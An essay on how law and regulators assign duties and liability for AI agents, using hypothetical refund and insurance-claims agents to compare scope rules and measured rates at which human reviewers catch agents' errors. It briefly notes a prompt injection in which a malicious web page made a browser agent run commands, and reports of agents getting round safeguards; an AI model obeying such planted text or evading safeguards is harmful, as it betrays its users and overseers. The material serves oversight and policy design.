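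The second difference concerns the operational design domain, the conditions for which a maker designs a feature. Even when those conditions are fixed, testers can't list every conceivable driving situation, according to *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026). For many agents, nobody has fixed them. Staufer and colleagues' index included only products that could handle vague instructions and general-purpose work. Browser agents also read pages written by strangers, which can contain instructions meant to take over the agent, a danger cars seldom face on the road. In 2025 security researchers found that text on a malicious web page could make Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, carry out commands.

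A third difficulty is stopping an agent safely. A car that loses its driver can slow down and halt, which is imperfect but usually better than driving on. But if the refund agent halts after paying a customer and before recording the payment, the shop may pay twice. The only control that Feng and colleagues require at L5 is an off switch. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, but they found none for four that run autonomously. Some business platforms only let a customer stop every agent at once.

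People may also be unsure when they have to step in. Lassiter and Bent cite a 2026 study by Shome and colleagues in which some users of agents misunderstood when a person needed to take over.

The comparison with driving is too pessimistic in one respect, though. The driver of a Level 3 car has to respond within seconds because the car is still moving, but most agents can wait. A draft refund does little harm if it sits in a queue for an hour, and the clerk can use that hour to look up the order. An agent can also ask questions before a problem arises. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code stopped for clarification on the hardest tasks more often than users interrupted it. Supervising an agent can therefore be much easier than supervising a car, if the employer leaves time for it.

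### Using levels to divide responsibility

Defenders of levels reply that the driving scale doesn't depend on the details of driving. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) argues that the scale grades which decisions the machine makes, within what bounds, and who is responsible when it fails. People still choose the destination at every level. On this view, an agent without a natural domain needs an owner to set one.

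The shop could do this for its refund agent by letting it decide alone on orders from the past 30 days worth less than $200, sending everything else to a clerk, and naming the person who deals with a refund that gets stuck. Within those limits, it would be quite clear who decides and who handles failures. The reply is much weaker for a general assistant that customers can use for any task, because the maker can't set such limits in advance and most customers won't set them.

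Interface applies the same idea to liability. As an agent's level rises and the user loses control, responsibility moves towards the developers, as it moves from the driver to the company under Britain's law on self-driving cars. The brief is inconsistent about where this begins. In its summary, the shift starts at Level 3, but in the main text users are responsible up to Level 3 and liability moves away from them at Levels 4 and 5. The brief also describes the British scheme as based on levels of autonomy, although the 2024 Act has no numbered levels.

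Interface acknowledges other limits. Britain's government will approve self-driving cars before use, but no authority does this for agents, and the British scheme has no track record yet. Users who escape liability by giving up control might also deploy very autonomous agents carelessly. Interface would therefore keep users responsible for choosing an agent sensibly, and developers responsible for building in adequate oversight.

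It also predicts a benefit from the incentives. If liability were highest for the most autonomous agents, developers might prefer to build agents with approval steps for things like payments. That would help where the steps work, but a step that catches one dangerous command in seven mainly shifts blame from the developer to the user. The developer could say that the user approved the command, which would put the user in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

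Levels are more useful here as a guide to the evidence than as a formula. Suppose the coding agent changes the live payment system at 10:05, while the programmer is in the meeting, and the shop loses money. A court would need to know which mode the agent was in, whether the programmer chose it or the maker had set it as the default, and whether the agent asked before acting. If it asked, the court would also need to know the wording of the request and how many other requests the programmer had approved that morning.

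## Current rules and regulators' statements on AI agents

The main rules for AI agents in late 2026 seldom depend on a level of autonomy. They still treat autonomy in quite different ways.

Suppose the refund agent pays one customer's $400 to somebody else. Under a rule in which autonomy triggers duties, the shop may have owed its customers testing or notice beforehand if the agent sent refunds by itself, but may have owed them nothing if the agent only drafted refunds. Under a rule in which autonomy excuses nobody, the shop can't escape responsibility in either case by saying that the software made the choice.

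A trigger can make a firm act before anything goes wrong, but it requires a line between assistance and autonomy, and firms can position their products on the side with lighter rules. A rule against excuses doesn't depend on such a line, but by itself it doesn't require anyone to test an agent.

| Rule or guidance | Legal force | What an agent's autonomy changes |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding, with the high-risk duties still to come | Helps define an AI system, and raises the oversight that a high-risk system needs |
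| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Voluntary | Calls for tighter limits and more checks |
| British consumer and data protection law | Binding | Doesn't reduce the business's responsibility |
| British financial regulation | Binding | An agent that starts to act may mean its supplier needs a licence |
| California's AB 316 | Binding | Gives a defendant no defence |

### The EU AI Act: a low threshold, then duties by use

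The AI Act has no separate category for agents. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as recommendations or decisions. A system needs very little autonomy to meet this definition. The Act's preamble requires only some independence from human involvement, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition include systems that need a person to supply the input, as long as they generate the output themselves. The refund agent is therefore an AI system under the Act whether it drafts refunds or sends them.

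The Act's heavier duties depend on what a system is for. An agent that pays refunds isn't high-risk, even if nobody checks its payments, because paying refunds isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Scoring job applicants is on the list, so an agent that does this is high-risk even if a recruiter reviews every score.

An agent built for no fixed use is harder to classify. Classification under the Act depends on the agent's *intended purpose*, which includes what the maker writes in instructions, advertisements and technical documents. If the maker of an office agent mentions only email, scheduling and spreadsheets, the agent has no stated high-risk purpose. But suppose a customer uses it to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a customer that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes over the maker's legal role and must manage the system's risks,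 document how it works and assess it against the Act's requirements.

Most customers would struggle to do this for an agent they didn't build. The original maker normally has to help them by providing information and technical access, unless it has clearly stated that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore remove the customer's right to that help while leaving the customer with all the duties.

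The maker's advertising limits this tactic. If a company promises help with any office task, the product's intended purpose arguably includes hiring, even if the company's terms exclude it. An authority could then hold the maker to the high-risk duties.

Autonomy matters more in the rules for the general-purpose models inside agents. Developers of these models have their own duties, with stricter ones for models that pose *systemic risk*. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it was trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. The Commission can also designate a model below that amount, based on several criteria that include the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can use.

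### What Article 14 asks of the person watching

Once a system is high-risk, Article 14 requires its maker to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
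- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

Oversight of a high-risk system must match its risks, context and level of autonomy. A more autonomous agent therefore needs stronger oversight, but only if its use brings it under the high-risk rules.

Article 14 requires an approval step only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where two people usually have to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. For other systems, the maker has to work out where a person is needed. An agent that emails rejections to 280 applicants overnight can't reverse them in the morning, because some applicants may already have accepted other jobs. A designer who takes seriously the requirement that outputs be reversible would hold the emails until a recruiter has looked at them.

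The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither duty specifies what share of errors these people must catch. A maker might try to comply by providing a dashboard and a stop button, but people may not use such controls when they should. The testers in Anthropic's experiment could have refused dangerous commands, yet they let most of them through. An authority can at least cite the word "effectively" when asking for evidence that the oversight works.

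These duties do not yet bind the makers of hiring agents. Under this year's amendment, the duties for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into products covered by other EU safety laws apply from 2 August 2028. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. Since August 2026, makers of AI systems have also had to ensure that people know when they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious.

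Some of the Commission's advisers want regulation to give more weight to autonomy. On 16 November 2026 its scientific advisers and its ethics group published a joint statement, which DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026) summarises. They call for tougher tests, closer supervision and better protections wherever a deployment is high-risk, hard to undo or highly autonomous. Under this approach, high autonomy alone would be enough to justify stricter treatment. Under the Act, a highly autonomous agent with no listed use avoids the high-risk duties. The statement is advice, and legislators would still have to define "highly autonomous".

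### Singapore: what to limit, approve and log

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework is voluntary and treats autonomy mainly as something an organisation can adjust to control risk.

Before deploying an agent, an organisation should consider what data the agent can reach, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions. The organisation should limit the agent to the tools and data its task requires. It should also give the agent its own identity, so that it can trace an action to a particular agent and to the person or department responsible.

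People should then approve actions at chosen checkpoints, such as before a payment, a permanent deletion or an unusual step. To keep approvals from becoming a habit, the framework recommends requests that are easy to understand, training for those who answer them, and regular checks on whether the oversight works. Organisations should also test agents before use, introduce them gradually, and log and monitor what they do.

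The shop might let its refund agent read orders but not customers' other records, limit refunds to the original card, and send any refund above $200 to a clerk for approval. It would log each refund and the reasons for it. To check the clerk, it could occasionally include a draft refund with the wrong amount and see whether the clerk notices. The shop would then have much better evidence of whether its approval step works than most laws on automated decisions require.

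The framework's weakness is that a careless firm can ignore it. It is also most useful to organisations that know what their agent is for. A consumer who buys a general assistant won't write a list of checkpoints, so the supplier's default settings will determine most of them.

### Britain: the business answers for its agent

British regulators are applying existing law to agents instead of waiting for an AI statute. Four of them work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the communications regulator Ofcom. On 30 October 2026 they published a joint statement on *personal AI agents*, which act for consumers. According to the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), the statement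 sets out how existing legal frameworks apply to these products.

In an earlier paper, the forum had described a five-level "spectrum of autonomy" running from "tool" to "autonomous actor", according to the law firm Ashurst. The top two levels are for agents that start and coordinate work with minimal human approval. They were still largely theoretical when the paper came out, according to Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI*. By OpenAI's own measure, its research agents were doing more work than its staff by August. A legal duty tied to the top two levels could therefore have gone from covering almost nothing to a good deal within months.

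The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), published on 9 March, tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied it. The guidance doesn't use levels of autonomy. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate its customers.

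One of the CMA's examples is an agent that processes refunds. The CMA says the business should design the agent to follow customers' legal rights, which differ between faulty goods and a change of mind, and any promises in its contracts. Someone with suitable experience should regularly review the agent's exchanges with customers. If the agent repeatedly fails to apply an extended returns period, the business should quickly correct the agent's instructions.

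This review is a better check than the clerk's approval in one respect, because a reviewer who reads the exchanges sees the customers whom the agent wrongly turned away, and a clerk who only approves drafts doesn't. The review is due whether the agent drafts refunds or sends them, so the shop can't avoid it by changing the setting. The CMA also calls for a "human in the loop", a phrase that often means a person who approves every action. Here it seems to mean someone who actively checks results, and the guidance doesn't say how many they should check.

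The data protection regulator, the ICO, took a similar position on 8 October. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that agents' autonomy is "not an excuse for poor compliance", according to Heaton (2026), in *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* The ICO had contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards. On the same day, it announced commitments from ten large AI companies on handling personal data, but these mostly concern model training and people's rights over their data.

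The ICO also opened a call for evidence on agents, which closed on 20 November and will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The call's six themes include security, logging and who counts as the *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data and has most of the legal duties (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The ICO asked firms 30 questions, including some on logs that reveal tampering and on identifiers for agents (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*).

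Those records would help an investigator tell whose instructions failed after a mistake, for example if a log shows that a customer's agent asked for a refund and the shop's agent sent it to the wrong account. The ICO's position prevents a firm from using an agent's independence as an excuse, but autonomy still triggers some duties, because British data protection law has extra safeguards for significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

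### When acting requires a licence

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) warned firms, in expectations published on 24 November, that an agent may need FCA authorisation if it goes from giving information to acting. Stan (2026), in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*, gives starting transactions, moving money, arranging borrowing and making investment decisions as examples. Some personal agents will need authorisation at launch, and others will need it later as they gain functions.

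This resembles the line between assistance and autonomy, but it depends on the activity. An agent that moves money after its user approves is still moving money, so an approval step doesn't obviously take its supplier out of scope. Some advice is also regulated. In Britain, recommending a particular investment can require authorisation even when a person does it and the customer makes the final choice.

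The FCA also said that a company that calls itself a technology provider may still need authorisation, because Parliament decides which activities require it. The company must judge whether its own activities do, at least until the regulator examines them. Banks remain fully responsible for AI they buy from others. They must also decide whether to accept a payment that an agent has ordered, a question the FCA raised but did not settle.

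### Meta's Muse and the user's settings

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on the same day as the FCA's warning. The CMA (2026) had talked to the company for several weeks beforehand, and Meta changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer to consumers. The CMA is still talking to Meta and will review how Muse works in practice.

Suppliers must tell people what could follow from giving an agent more access or autonomy, and make both easy to control. How they present an agent must match how it works and what the contract says, with no surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. California's case against Tesla concerned a similar mismatch between a product's name and its abilities, but it came years after Tesla began using the name, whereas the CMA intervened before British consumers had the product.

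However, control over an agent's settings can count against the user. The CMA encourages people to check their settings regularly and suggests that some may want to start slowly. If someone turns off approvals and the agent buys the wrong flight, the supplier can point to that choice. Whether this is fair depends on how the supplier explained the setting and which option it made the default. If the explanation was poor, the customer can cite the CMA's requirement for clear information at the time of use.

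Regulators find it hard to keep up with these launches. In a letter to ministers on 16 November, quoted in Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score* (2026), the four regulators complained that firms' engagement had not been "consistently early or open". Loosemore adds that the government has published no position on agents that use public services for citizens. A mistaken benefit claim can do more damage than a wrongly booked flight, and consumer law might not help.

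### AB 316 and federal standards in the United States

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, defendants sued over harm allegedly caused by AI they developed, modified or used may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law defines AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy", so nobody has to establish how autonomous the product was.

The statute removes only one defence. The injured person still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other legal wrong. The defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, argue that it wasn't foreseeable, or blame someone else.

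If the refund agent charges a customer $400 instead of refunding it, and the customer's rent payment then fails, AB 316 bars the shop from arguing that the agent acted alone. The shop might argue instead that no reasonable shop would have foreseen such an error, which is close to the same excuse. A court could answer that wrong payments are a foreseeable result of letting software make payments, even if nobody could have predicted this one. The agent's maker could still blame the clerk who approved the charge. AB 316 therefore doesn't protect the person in Elish's moral crumple zone, because it allows blaming the human who supervised the agent.

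Federal work on agents consists mostly of standards and advice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology asked the public about the security of agents in January 2026 and began an initiative on standards for them the next month. One subject of the initiative is how a computer system can identify which agent is making a request and who authorised it. These projects don't establish who owes which duties, but an agreed way to identify agents would make rules that require logs or limits easier to enforce.

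American and allied cyber agencies have also published joint guidance on securing agents. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* lists the guidance's main recommendations as minimal access, rigorous monitoring, gradual deployment and mandatory human approval for high-risk actions. The law firm describes agentic AI as acting with "little to no human oversight". That wording is harmless in a summary of security advice, but a rule that used it to define its scope would repeat the problem with California's 2012 statute on cars, because an organisation that added human approval as advised could argue that it no longer had an agent.

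### If nobody can blame the agent, who pays?

Barring an excuse doesn't settle how responsibility is divided among the companies involved. One company may train the model, another build the agent, and a third use it to deal with customers. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds fundamental gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

The CMA compares the agent to an employee, but a shop can't retrain a model as it could an employee. If an update makes the model misread dates, thousands of shops might wrongly refuse refunds in the same week. Each shop would be responsible for how its own customers were treated, but only the model's developer could fix the fault, and regulators might never contact that developer.

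The shop should be responsible partly because it chose the agent and decided what it may do, and because customers need somebody they can identify. They shouldn't have to find out whose model it was before getting $400 back. The CMA also expects a business that buys an agent to check that the supplier has prepared it to comply with consumer law, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to prepare it.

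A shop can also try to recover its losses under its contract with the supplier. SCL's *When AI Acts* points out that such a contract doesn't remove the shop's liability to the regulator, so the customer is still protected. The contract helps only a business with the bargaining power to get good terms, which a large bank probably has but a small shop that clicks through a standard agreement probably lacks.

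Developers also bear some responsibility under the rules. AB 316 names them alongside users, and the FCA directs its warning partly at technology companies. With a personal agent like Muse, the developer and the supplier are the same company, so the gap is much smaller than for a model that passes through several firms.

In the EU, a revised product liability directive will apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person can claim from the manufacturer of a defective agent without proving negligence, and possibly from the developer of a defective model inside it. The directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial losses, so a customer whose refund an agent sent to a stranger would still have to pursue the shop.

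## Five ways to decide which agents owe which duties, applied to one example

A lawmaker who wants firms to prevent wrong payments, not only compensate people afterwards, has to decide which agents the preventive duties cover. Five possible scope rules give different answers for the same agent.

The example is a hypothetical home insurer in the European Union that uses an agent to handle claims. The agent reads the claim file, works out what the insurer owes and proposes a payment. A clerk clicks "approve", and the agent pays. The figures are also hypothetical, except for the rates at which people catch errors, which come from experiments.

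### What a clerk can check in 72 seconds

The agent makes 400 proposals in an eight-hour day. That leaves 72 seconds for each if the clerk takes no breaks. If a proper check of the policy, the photographs and the repair estimate takes five minutes, 400 checks would take more than 33 hours.

Suppose 5% of the proposals are wrong, or 20 a day. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how often people approve an agent's bad requests. Each of 80 volunteers used one of four approval screens, and half of the requests broke the user's instructions. With an ordinary prompt, people approved 55% of the bad requests. Another group saw the user's original instruction, the agent's earlier steps and a statement of what the action would do, and approved 24.2%. The table applies both rates to the insurer.

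| | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that explains the consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals caught, out of 20 | 9 | 15 |
| Wrong payments made | 11 | 5 |
| Correct payments held up, out of 380 | 32 | 54 |
| Median time per decision in the study | 16.3 seconds | 33.2 seconds |

Over 250 working days, about 2,750 wrong payments would go out with the ordinary prompt and about 1,200 with the better one. The better prompt also delays more people who are owed money. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. A plain log of the same facts cut bad approvals to 32.5%, and the further gain from arranging them well was too uncertain to rely on.

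The real clerk would probably do worse, because only one proposal in 20 is wrong, while half the requests the volunteers saw were bad. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the clerk caught wrong payments at that rate, about 17 of the 20 would go out.

Both groups' median times were well under 72 seconds, so time isn't the only limit. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes skimming as a decision that weighs effort against benefit, one that even a careful reviewer will make when the consequences of a missed error feel remote. It cites research in which people engaged more when checking took less effort or a mistake seemed more serious.

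### Five draft rules

Suppose the duties are to test the agent before use, keep logs of its work and have an outsider check the results. The wording below sketches how a law might assign them.

| Scope rule | Possible wording | Who has to prove what | Where lawmakers have tried it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared level | The duties apply to agents whose provider classifies them as acting without approval | The regulator must show that the firm's declaration is false | Cars |
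| Permitted actions | The duties apply to agents that can make payments or do anything else that is hard to undo | The firm lists what the agent can do, and the regulator compares the list with the agent's access rights | Financial licensing, which Britain's regulator now applies to agents |
| Presumed autonomy | An agent that can act counts as autonomous unless the firm shows that its supervision works | The firm must prove that its staff catch errors | Nowhere among the laws on cars, medicine and automated decisions |
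| Graded duties | Basic duties apply to any agent that materially influences a decision about a person, and more apply as its role and possible harm grow | The firm documents the agent's role and meets the duties for that grade | Diagnostic software, and driver assistance in Europe |
| Duties at every level | Anyone who uses an agent must report serious harm in which it was involved | The regulator must show only that harm occurred and an agent took part | Crash reports for cars |

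Only the rule on permitted actions has a working counterpart for AI agents. Evidence for the others comes from other products or doesn't exist yet, although Colorado's law on automated decisions will test part of the graded approach starting in 2027.

### A declared level of autonomy

The insurer would declare that a person approves every payment, and the duties wouldn't apply. The declaration would be true even on a day when the clerk let 17 wrong payments through. A shopkeeper whose agent sorts emails might owe all the duties, because that agent acts alone. Filling in the declaration costs almost nothing, but the duties that follow can be expensive for a low-risk user.

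Some proposals for sorting agents by risk have the same weakness in a less obvious form. *Recursive Governance* (2026) scores an agent by multiplying its impact, up to 10, by its autonomy, up to 5. It then combines the product with a score for the agent's tools, up to 20:

risk = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tools

If the claims agent scores 6 for impact and 10 for tools, and the insurer rates its autonomy at 4, the total is 18.4, which puts it in the middle of three tiers. If the insurer cites the clerk's involvement and rates autonomy at 2, the total is 11.2 and the agent drops to the lowest tier, so an insurer could get lighter treatment just by adding a button.

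The strongest objection to declared levels is therefore that they describe how the firm set up the agent, not how anyone uses it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) responds to this objection. The working draft, co-written by Mike Hsu, who used to head the American agency that supervises national banks, proposes standard profiles of what each agent does and how well the evidence supports it, with five tiers of autonomy from T0 to T4. An agent is at T2 if a person approves every material action and the approval logs show real review, with time spent, edits and some rejections. If the clerk approves by reflex, the agent is at T3, whatever its settings.

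The claims agent could then move up a tier without any change to the software. This is a much better use of levels, but it works because the firm no longer decides the level by declaring it. The maker's label isn't enough either, since the tier applies to the agent as a particular institution has set it up.

### What the agent may do and whether anyone can undo it

Under a rule based on permitted actions, the duties apply because the agent can move money, regardless of the clerk's button. Hsu and colleagues sort actions into twelve classes, from reading files to creating other agents, and list moving funds as irreversible. Based on actions alone, they consider an agent that reads files unsupervised less risky than one that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. A regulator can also check whether the agent has access to the payment system far more easily than whether the clerk is paying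 attention.

The insurer might respond by splitting the work so that the agent only writes a recommendation and the clerk's click triggers a separate program that sends the money. Recommendations count as fully reversible in the twelve classes. Hsu and colleagues would address this by recording what connected agents can do together, but a law would need to extend that principle to ordinary programs.

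But separating the payment is sometimes justified. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that detecting errors afterwards can't be enough when harm is both irreversible and larger than a firm can accept. In those cases, it proposes either denying the agent permission or sending the action through a separate path with its own authorisation. The insurer's separate program is a real safeguard if it refuses, say, payments above €1,000 or to a bank account added that week, but it adds no protection if it pays whatever the clerk clicks.

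Firms could also score themselves leniently. In the framework by Liu and colleagues, an agent goes into the top risk tier if it scores high on any one of twelve dimensions. Their rubric gives the highest score for action authority to agents that can execute transactions in full. Yet their example of an agent for purchases, payments and claims gets the lowest score, which the rubric reserves for read-only or advisory systems, so it goes into the middle tier. A decision-support system that only advises goes into the top tier because it handles regulated data. Liu and colleagues call the scores illustrative and acknowledge that scoring is subjective, but an insurer with a reason to avoid the top tier could also score an agent that makes payments as advisory.

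The main objection is that nobody can write a good list. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) sorts agents' actions into four risk tiers, and puts two uses of the same tool in different tiers depending on the details. Paying €40 to the account on file for a broken window is a different act from paying €40,000 to a new account. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), categories that are too coarse block safe actions, but ones that are too fine become a burden to maintain.

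A few thresholds would solve much of this. The law could exempt payments under €200, with a daily limit so that an agent can't make thousands of them. Without an exemption like this, a corner shop whose agent refunds €30 purchases would owe the same duties as the insurer.

A list of dangerous actions can also miss harm from inaction, as when the refund agent drafts nothing for a customer who is owed money. The list should therefore include denying someone money they may be owed.

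### A presumption that the agent is autonomous

Here the insurer starts with the full duties and can earn lighter ones by proving that the clerk catches errors. It makes sense to put the burden on the insurer, because it has the logs and controls the clerk's workload. The evidence would also have to be recent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who supervise agents get worse at it, as they tire of approving requests and lose practice at the underlying task.

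The insurer could test its reviewers by planting wrong proposals among the real ones and blocking payments on the planted ones before they go out. Hsu and colleagues suggest such tests for any agent whose tier depends on human approval. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds a test that uses real cases. An expert with enough time decides the right answer, and the firm compares it with what reviewers decide under their normal workload. The paper also recommends a maximum workload for each reviewer.

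Suppose the law sets the pass mark at 80% of planted errors. Neither prompt in the table would reach it. The insurer could improve its result by planting obvious errors, such as a payment with two extra zeros, or by telling the clerk the day of the test. It could also encourage the clerk to reject nearly everything. An independent assessor should therefore choose the cases, and the test should count correct payments that the clerk blocks as well as wrong ones that get through.

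Small firms would find this hard. An insurer with few claims might manage only 20 planted errors, too few to measure a clerk's catch rate reliably. A clerk who catches 76% of errors in the long run would still have about a 45% chance of catching at least 16 of the 20 and passing. Larger samples take more of the clerk's time, and an assessor costs money.

For some payments, review isn't worth its cost at all. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out the trade-off in a formula for the expected cost of each action:

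cost = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here *a* is the share of actions that nobody reviews, *c* is the cost of one review and *h* is the expected harm from one unreviewed action. The last term, *β*, represents how errors spread. In the book's example, a purchasing agent that misreads one web page places forty overpriced orders before anyone checks. If *h* is at least as large as *c*, the cheapest policy is to review every action. If *h* is 80% of *c* and *β* is 1.5, the cheapest policy is to leave about 8% of actions unreviewed.

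At €30 an hour, the clerk's 72 seconds cost €0.60. If 5% of proposals are wrong and the average error costs €20, the expected harm is €1 per payment, so under the formula the insurer should review them all. But the formula assigns no harm to reviewed actions, as if reviewers caught every mistake. A clerk who catches 45% of errors prevents only €0.45 of harm per review, which is less than the review costs, while one who catches 76% prevents €0.76. The presumption gives the insurer a reason to measure how many errors the clerk catches, because until it does, it can't tell whether the clerk is worth employing on small claims.

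For claims where the average error costs €400, the expected harm is €20 and even poor review pays for itself. These prices are assumptions, and the book acknowledges that nobody has estimated the formula's terms. It proposes measuring them in a real deployment. The insurer's calculation may also leave out claimants' losses from mistakes.

The presumption might lead the insurer to dismiss the clerk, which is a more serious objection than cost. The insurer would have little reason to pay someone to click if the agent counts as autonomous anyway. Dismissing the clerk would sometimes be an improvement, because good automatic checks, like those that outperformed Anthropic's human testers, are better than a clerk who provides only legal cover. Where people do catch errors, the lighter duties have to be valuable enough to the insurer to justify keeping those people.

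Two ideas from driving resemble this rule. UN Regulation 171 requires assisted cars to check that the driver is engaged, and Koopman has proposed presuming a defect when an inattentive driver crashes. Neither uses a presumption to decide which products a law covers.

### Graded duties that begin with assistance

A graded rule would cover the insurer as soon as the agent starts drafting payments. The lowest grade might require the insurer to keep logs, tell claimants that software assessed their claim, and show the clerk checkable reasons for each proposal, much as the FDA expects of exempt medical software. The next grade might add tests with planted errors. An agent that pays without a clerk would also need an independent assessment.

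This removes most of the incentive to keep a token approval step. When the insurer removes the clerk, it takes on one more duty instead of going from none to all of them. It can still try to stay in a lower grade by understating the agent's role, for example as "organising claim files", even though the clerk accepts nearly every figure the agent produces. The rule's wording should therefore refer to the agent's influence on the outcome, which the insurer's records would show.

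Grading agents by purpose works only if the list of purposes is complete. Under the EU AI Act, the clerk's role wouldn't affect whether the agent is high-risk. But according to the insurance blog Burning Cost (2026), the Act's entry on insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. The home insurer's claims agent isn't on the list, so the high-risk duties wouldn't apply to it even if it paid every claim alone. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a supplier at least can't keep a more general insurance agent off the list with an exclusion that its own marketing contradicts.

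Critics can fairly object that graded duties cover a lot of harmless software and that the costs fall hardest on small firms. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites research finding that the EU's data protection law reduced technology firms' profits by about 2.1% and burdened smaller firms disproportionately. The book suggests reserving the heaviest duties for the largest organisations, as India's data protection law can do. Under that approach, a local broker with one claims assistant would keep logs and tell its customers about the assistant, while a national insurer would also pay for tests. People would still disagree over whether a tool that tidies the clerk's grammar "materially influences" anything, but a wrong answer matters less when the lowest duties are light.

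### Duties that apply whatever the level

Suppose every firm had to report any error above €5,000 in a claim an agent had worked on, and any repeated error that affected 50 or more people. The insurer couldn't avoid this duty by adding or removing the clerk. A small user with no such errors would have nothing to file, though it would need to know which of its work had involved an agent.

The second threshold matters because the claims agent's mistakes are often small. If it deducts the wrong excess from every storm claim, each customer might lose €150, and someone would have to look at the claims together to see how much harm it had done.

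Reports can also show why supervision fails. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and computer files. Weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions went ahead without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the action would do. A regulator with similar reports from insurers would know whether to worry more about missing approval prompts or uninformative ones.

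The insurer could most easily escape the duty by not looking for wrong payments, since customers who receive too much seldom complain and those who receive too little may not know. The insurer might also record a wrong payment as the clerk's mistake, since the clerk approved it. The duty should cover any claim in which an agent took part, whoever was at fault, and include a random check of finished cases. At five minutes each, checking 20 claims a week would take less than two hours.

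One objection is that reports arrive after the damage and regulators may lack the staff to read them. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that effective oversight of agents needs technical expertise and costly investment that governments struggle to provide, and that occasional checks don't equip regulators to intervene. Late discovery is tolerable when the insurer can repay what it owes with interest, but not when a family has already moved out of a flooded house it couldn't afford to repair. For harm of that kind, reporting can only supplement limits on what the agent may do.

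America's crash-reporting order shows that such a duty can produce evidence that nobody else has. But a car crash is easier to notice than a wrong valuation, which is only a number in a file.

### Would insurance law and the courts be enough?

Some lawyers and firms would reject all five rules, because insurers already have supervisors and customers can already sue. For this insurer, the argument about supervisors is strong. In an August 2025 opinion, the EU's insurance authority explains how existing insurance law applies to AI, including human oversight and record-keeping (EIOPA, 2025). According to the law firm William Fry, insurers have to assess each system's impact in two steps and match their controls to the risk. Investment Officer lists claims management among the uses that need scrutiny. A supervisor could therefore ask today how the clerk checks 400 proposals, without deciding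 whether the agent is autonomous.

The opinion gives supervisors a basis for asking questions but doesn't say how much checking is enough. DLA Piper (2025) describes the opinion's approach as flexible, with measures that depend on the actual risks, so the insurer makes that judgement first. Other sectors have less guidance. In April 2026, American banking agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on managing model risk. Hsu and colleagues say this gave banks flexibility but also left supervisors' expectations undefined. Many users of agents, including the shop with its refunds, have no specialist supervisor.

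Liability fills part of the gap. The insurer bears the cost of overpayments, so it has its own reasons to prevent them. A claimant who receives too little can sue under the policy, but few people will do so over €150. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) notes that the EU's revised product liability rules let courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Those rules don't cover purely financial losses like this one, and the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in February 2025.

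Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, points out that customers and regulators can't tell from a correct payment whether the person behind it would have caught a wrong one, and that people lose the ability to catch errors when the system is good. A supplier could vouch for its supervision by promising to pay whenever the supervision fails. But the promise is worth only as much as the supplier can afford, and in January 2026 insurers introduced exclusions for generative AI. Courts can help most when a loss is large and someone can trace it to the agent, but the claimant who was underpaid by €150 may never learn that an agent calculated the payment.
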